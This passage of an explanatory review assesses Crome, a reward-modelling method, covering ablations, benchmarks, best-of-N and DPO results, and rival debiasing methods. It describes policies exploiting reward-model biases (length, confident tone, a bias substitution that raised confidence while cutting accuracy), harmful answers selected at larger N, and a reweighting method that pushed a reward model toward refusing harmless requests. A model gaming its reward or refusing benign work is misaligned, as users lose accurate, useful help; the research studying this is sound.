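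In the main text of the 2026 ICLR paper, Srivastava and colleagues write that every kind of neutral pair outperforms causal pairs alone. However, two of the four versions with ties score slightly lower than causal pairs alone on RewardBench, and the standard version scores lower on reWordBench. The 2025 version included a sentence noting that content-aligned ties were best on reWordBench. The ICLR version omits that sentence but keeps the chart.

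Another experiment tested whether the choice of attributes matters. The researchers replaced the oracle's list with five fixed attributes that they considered spurious (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice) and rewrote answers along those. RewardBench accuracy was clearly lower than with standard Crome, so not every kind of rewriting by a strong language model works as well. But the fixed attributes were both superficial and the same for every prompt, and either could have lowered accuracy. To test whether Crome needs a separate list for each prompt, the researchers could have used a fixed list of sensible qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, or simply told the model to make the answer better or worse.

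### More data, a strong oracle or distillation

To test whether the quantity of training data explains Crome's lead, Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM 25% and then 50% more training examples. RRM's RewardBench average hardly changed, going from 82.5% to 82.8% and 82.6%. They also cut Crome's data to four-fifths and two-thirds of the usual amount. Crome's RewardBench average fell to 85.8% and 86.0%, while its reWordBench score stayed at about 73.5%. Quantity alone therefore explains the lead poorly, although Crome's lead on RewardBench shrinks from 5.4 points to about 3.4 with the reduced data.

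These comparisons match the cost of the data but not its source. Crome's additional pairs reflect the judgement of Gemini 2.0 Flash, while RRM's contain only reshuffled answers. A fairer baseline would use the same budget to have Gemini label more ordinary pairs, but the paper doesn't include one.

The quality of the oracle matters. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT named the attributes and wrote the rewrites, Crome averaged 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 87.8% and 73.1% with Gemini. Its RewardBench average was still 2.6 points above RRM's, but that is half the usual gain, and its Chat-Hard score fell 3.3 points below RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as evidence for the causal method, but the loss of the other half is equally good evidence that much of the benefit depends on the oracle.

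To test whether Crome simply copies the oracle's judgement into a smaller model, a process known as distillation, the researchers had the oracles judge RewardBench themselves. Gemini averaged 85.0%, against 87.9% for the Crome model trained on its rewrites. Gemma-3-27B-IT averaged 83.0%, against 85.2% for the model trained on its rewrites. A copy would not normally outscore the original, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that Crome does more than distil the oracle's judgement.

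The category scores make that conclusion less secure. A third of the student's lead over Gemini comes from Chat, where the plain reward model, trained without Gemini's help, had an even bigger lead. On Safety, the source of Crome's largest gain, the student scored 87.0% and Gemini 86.3%, while Gemma's student scored 2.6 points below Gemma. So on Safety the students ended up close to their teachers' level or below it, as we would expect from distillation. Gemini and Gemma also judged the answers without rubrics or special prompting. Gemini might well have scored higher if it had first listed the attributes that matter, as it did when it made the training data.

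### Better data and a harder benchmark

UltraFeedback is a weak starting point for a reward model, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20,000 prompts from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a stronger preference data set. The RewardBench averages were 85.4% for the plain model, 88.6% for RRM and 90.4% for Crome. Crome's gain over RRM was 1.8 points on RewardBench, a third of the gain with UltraFeedback, and 1.9 points on reWordBench.

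Most of the shrinkage is in Safety. The plain model trained on Skywork scored 88.7% there, higher than Crome trained on all of UltraFeedback. Crome added only 1.2 points to RRM's result. Its rewrites seem to have added information about harmful requests that UltraFeedback lacked but Skywork already contained. Even on reWordBench, the plain Skywork model scored 76.4%, compared with 73.1% for Crome trained on UltraFeedback. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to improve the preference data first. The best open reward model in the ranking by Lambert and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, already averaged 90.8% on the same four categories.

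RewardBench 2 is harder, partly because most of its items offer four answers instead of two. Crome, trained on UltraFeedback, averaged 63.6%, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for the plain model. It beat RRM on factuality (65.3% to 55.8%), safety (66.7% to 57.3%), and, by 2 points, items with several equally good answers.

On maths, Crome's model scored 61.8%, below both RRM (66.1%) and the plain model (63.9%). It also came last on precise instruction following, with 31.9% against 37.5% for RRM and 33.8% for the plain model. Both categories are small, and the gaps to RRM are only eight or nine items each, so they could be due to chance. Still, the maths score doesn't support the idea that Crome's model is better at judging mathematical reasoning in general. The instruction-following score may reflect a drawback of the method. Precise instructions often concern form, such as the length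 or layout of an answer, and a reward model that has learned to discount form could miss cases where the user asked for a specific one.

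## Using the model to select answers and train policies

Ranking fixed pairs tests a reward model's usefulness only indirectly. Srivastava and colleagues also used their reward models to select new answers and to train on them. In these tests, Gemma-2-9B-IT generated the answers and was the base for the pairwise reward models.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Because a pairwise model doesn't score answers individually, the researchers shuffle the N answers and take the first as the provisional winner. The reward model compares it with the second answer, then compares the winner with the third, and so on. This takes N − 1 comparisons, or 31 for N = 32, whereas comparing every pair would take 496.

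However, a single mistake can eliminate the best answer. If the reward model prefers the best answer to any other with 95% probability and its errors are independent, the best answer wins 89% of the time at N = 4 but only 48% of the time at N = 32, because it must win about 16 comparisons on average instead of about two. The provisional winner also always comes first in the model's input, so any bias toward the first position favors it.

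Srivastava and colleagues ran this procedure on all 2,985 RewardBench prompts and had GPT-4 compare the answers that different reward models chose. At N = 4, Crome's choice beat RRM's on 28% of prompts and lost on 14%. At N = 32, it won on 45% and lost on 22%. Its results against the plain model were almost the same.

Crome's two-to-one lead over RRM is clear, but it doesn't grow with N. Crome won 66.5% of the decided cases at N = 4 and 67.4% at N = 32, a difference small enough to be chance. Its margin over all prompts widened only because ties fell from 58% to 33%. Many ties are probably prompts on which both reward models chose the same answer, which happens less often when there are more answers to choose from. Srivastava and colleagues argue that rare spurious cues typically appear at large N. If these cues misled the baselines more as N grew, but didn't mislead Crome, Crome should have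 won a growing share of the decided cases.

GPT-4 was instructed to judge accuracy, relevance and completeness, and to disregard style, formatting, length and politeness unless they affected clarity or usefulness. These criteria suit a test of content, but they are close to the standard Crome was trained on. Lamparth and colleagues cite several studies in which language models acting as judges favoured long answers, so the instructions may not have worked fully. They also don't mention safety, although a quarter of the prompts come from RewardBench's Safety category. A judge that followed them literally might rank a detailed harmful reply above a refusal. The Crome paper gives no results by category.

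GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, needs no such judge because each problem has a known answer. Crome chose more accurately than both baselines as N rose to 16. The paper shows this only in a plot whose scale runs from 85% to 89%, so the gain is at most a few percentage points. Still, one language model wrote all the candidates, so a reward model can't pick correct answers by recognising an author's style, as it might on RewardBench's maths pairs.

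### Harmful answers

WildGuardTest contains harmful and benign prompts. The WildGuard classifier labels each answer as harmful or not, and as a refusal or not. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts for which the selected answer complied.

| N | Plain model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 36.7 |
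| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

Crome selected fewer harmful answers at every N. Its lead over RRM grew from 0.3 points at N = 2 to 2.6 at N = 16, then fell to 2.3 at N = 32.

But selecting from more answers made the results worse with all three reward models. Harmful compliance rose by 9.4 points with the plain model and by 7.2 with Crome, a little under a quarter less, even though Crome has a high Safety score on RewardBench. With 32 answers to choose from, Crome did about as badly as the plain model did with 16. Harmful compliance probably rose because a larger sample more often includes a rare harmful reply for the reward model to pick.

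The improvement came with few extra refusals of benign prompts. At N = 32, the selected answers were refusals for 6.0% of benign prompts with Crome, 6.3% with RRM and 5.8% with the plain model. Srivastava and colleagues put the increase at under half a percentage point. It was slightly larger at N = 8, at 0.7 points over the plain model and 0.9 over RRM.

### Training with direct preference optimisation

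Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to train a policy, which is the usual term for the language model that a reward model helps to improve. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a reinforcement learning loop. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

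where π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β again limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one.

Training was on-policy, using answers the policy generated itself. In each of three rounds, the policy generated four answers per prompt, the reward model selected the best and worst, and the policy trained on that pair. The researchers then tested the policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, whose length-controlled win rate estimates how often its answers would win if they were no longer than the competing answers.

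| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |

Crome's policy had a win rate 3.7 points higher than RRM's after the correction for length, although its raw win rate was 1.1 points lower. Its answers were 9% shorter than RRM's but only 4% shorter than the plain model's. The correction lowered the win rate of Crome's policy by 18.6 points, compared with 23.4 for RRM's and 25.3 for the plain model's. The win rate of Crome's policy therefore depended less on length than the other two did, but length still accounted for much of its raw win rate.

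ODIN, by Chen and colleagues (2024), targets length directly. Its reward model has two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other to be independent of it. Developers discard the first and use the second as the reward. In this test, ODIN's policy wrote answers about half as long as the other policies' answers and had the lowest win rate on both measures. This suggests a trade-off. Longer answers sometimes contain more useful information, so removing everything associated with length can remove some of that information too.

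ODIN's poor result may also reflect a weak reimplementation. Lamparth and colleagues report that ODIN did better than ordinary reward models at equal length in its original tests, but that two other teams reimplemented it and found no advantage. In one of those attempts, the trained policy did worse than the model it started from.

RRM's results also depend on the setup. In its developers' DPO experiment, RRM beat the plain reward model by 19 points after correcting for length, and the answers became shorter. In the Crome team's experiment, RRM gained only 3.8 points, and the answers became longer. The Crome paper measures Crome's lead in one training setup with one policy, and gives no margin of error for it.

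### What these tests leave open

In the best-of-N tests, Srivastava and colleagues didn't measure how the length or formatting of the selected answers changes as N grows, though they already had the necessary answers. If Crome resists these cues, the answers it selects should stay closer to the candidates' average length than the baselines' selections do. The claim that Crome reduces the exploitation of such cues in best-of-N is inferred from better outcomes, which could also come from judging accuracy or harm better.

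The paper also doesn't test online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps writing new answers and learning from their scores. This optimizes against the reward model much harder than best-of-N does. Best-of-N can only select an answer that appears among its N samples, so it can't make any answer more than N times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, a small bias in the reward model that hardly matters at N = 32 could dominate the trained policy's answers.

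### When correcting one bias strengthens another

The length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows a possible effect of this kind of pressure. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The reward model was a strong open one from the Skywork series. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each reward and ran each setting four times.

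The penalty shortened the answers as intended, from an average of 204 tokens to 170 at the highest setting. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a standard capability test would not have revealed these problems.

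Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their explanation is that reward models tend to score confident answers higher and hedging takes up words, so a policy penalised for length has two reasons to drop its hedges. They didn't test this mechanism directly, and the experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The size of the accuracy drop is also uncertain. The heavily penalised model's 95% interval is 29% to 52%, though this is still below the 53% to 58% for the unpenalised model.

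They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the starting language model. The outcome then changes, but the test scores don't. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to measure both quality and other possible biases in the answers that the policy produces with and without the correction.

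Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) that subtracts the part of each reward score that the answer's length predicts. Over all AlpacaEval answers, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. After the correction, one reward model's accuracy in selecting GSM8K answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

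The theory covers corrections that reduce reliance on one specified feature, so it doesn't formally apply to Crome, which doesn't specify any. Crome may be less prone to this failure because it doesn't penalize the policy for every extra word. But the difference between fixed test sets and a policy's own answers affects any reward model. For example, Crome's accuracy on RewardBench pairs where the correct answer is shorter doesn't show how length affects its scores for 32 answers from the same language model.

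Crome could also introduce new biases. In the global-warming example, the oracle improved accuracy by adding mechanisms to an answer. A policy trained on such a reward might learn to add explanations that sound specific, whether or not they are true. No experiment has shown this effect, but the published tests would probably not detect it because they don't measure the policy's confidence or how much detail it invents.

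### Outside assessments and rival methods

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning, including Crome, and found that none reported enough evidence to certify success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Crome was one of twelve that reported better outcomes but left possible side effects unmeasured. They note that all of Crome's policy results use one language model, and that the only side effects measured were answer length under DPO and refusals of benign prompts under best-of-N.

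Lamparth and colleagues reran two length corrections but judged Crome by its published figures, so their assessment is not a replication. All the Crome results described above come from its developers. The ICLR paper gives the data sets, the main training settings and most of the prompts needed for a rerun, but it omits the safety template.

A rival method measures directly how well an answer fits its prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, criticise Crome for relying on extra training data without measuring this. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. Each prompt in the decoder's training data has four answers by different authors, so what the answers share should reflect the prompt, while differences in style should average out. The reconstruction error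 e then enters the reward model's loss:

−log σ((s₁ − s₂) + k × (e₁ − e₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and k sets the weight of the decoder. If the preferred answer fits the prompt better, e₁ is smaller than e₂, and the reward model needs a wider gap between the scores to reach the same loss.

The decoder ranked the original answer above a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones. It therefore measures relevance, and the reward model still has to learn about quality from the preference data. Because refusals can look off-topic, Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the preferred answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by too much.

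On RewardBench, Lu and colleagues' method raised a Gemma-2-9B reward model from 83.2% to 86.8%. Crome raised a Bradley-Terry model with the same base from 79.1% to 85.5%. The two teams used different preference data, so these figures don't show which method is better. Lu and colleagues also report that best-of-N selection with their model gave shorter answers and higher length-controlled win rates. Crome's best-of-N tests don't include this kind of measurement.

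Other approaches have less comparable evidence:

- **Separating quality from bias inside the model.** Ng and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can recover the two as separate factors under an assumed causal diagram. Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data can't confirm the diagram, and that the experiments are small or use synthetic data.
- **Correcting the reward model at inference.** Fein and colleagues remove a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations, without retraining it. When Lamparth and colleagues tested this with 64 answers per prompt, four of five corrected reward models beat their uncorrected versions, with length-controlled win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. The fifth lost, with 46.2%.
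- **Reweighting the training data.** Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) give more or less weight to existing preference pairs according to their estimated effect on a benchmark. According to Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy on one group of safety items fell by 44 points. The method had reduced the weight of pairs in which a long, helpful reply beat a short refusal, and the reward model shifted towards refusing harmless requests.
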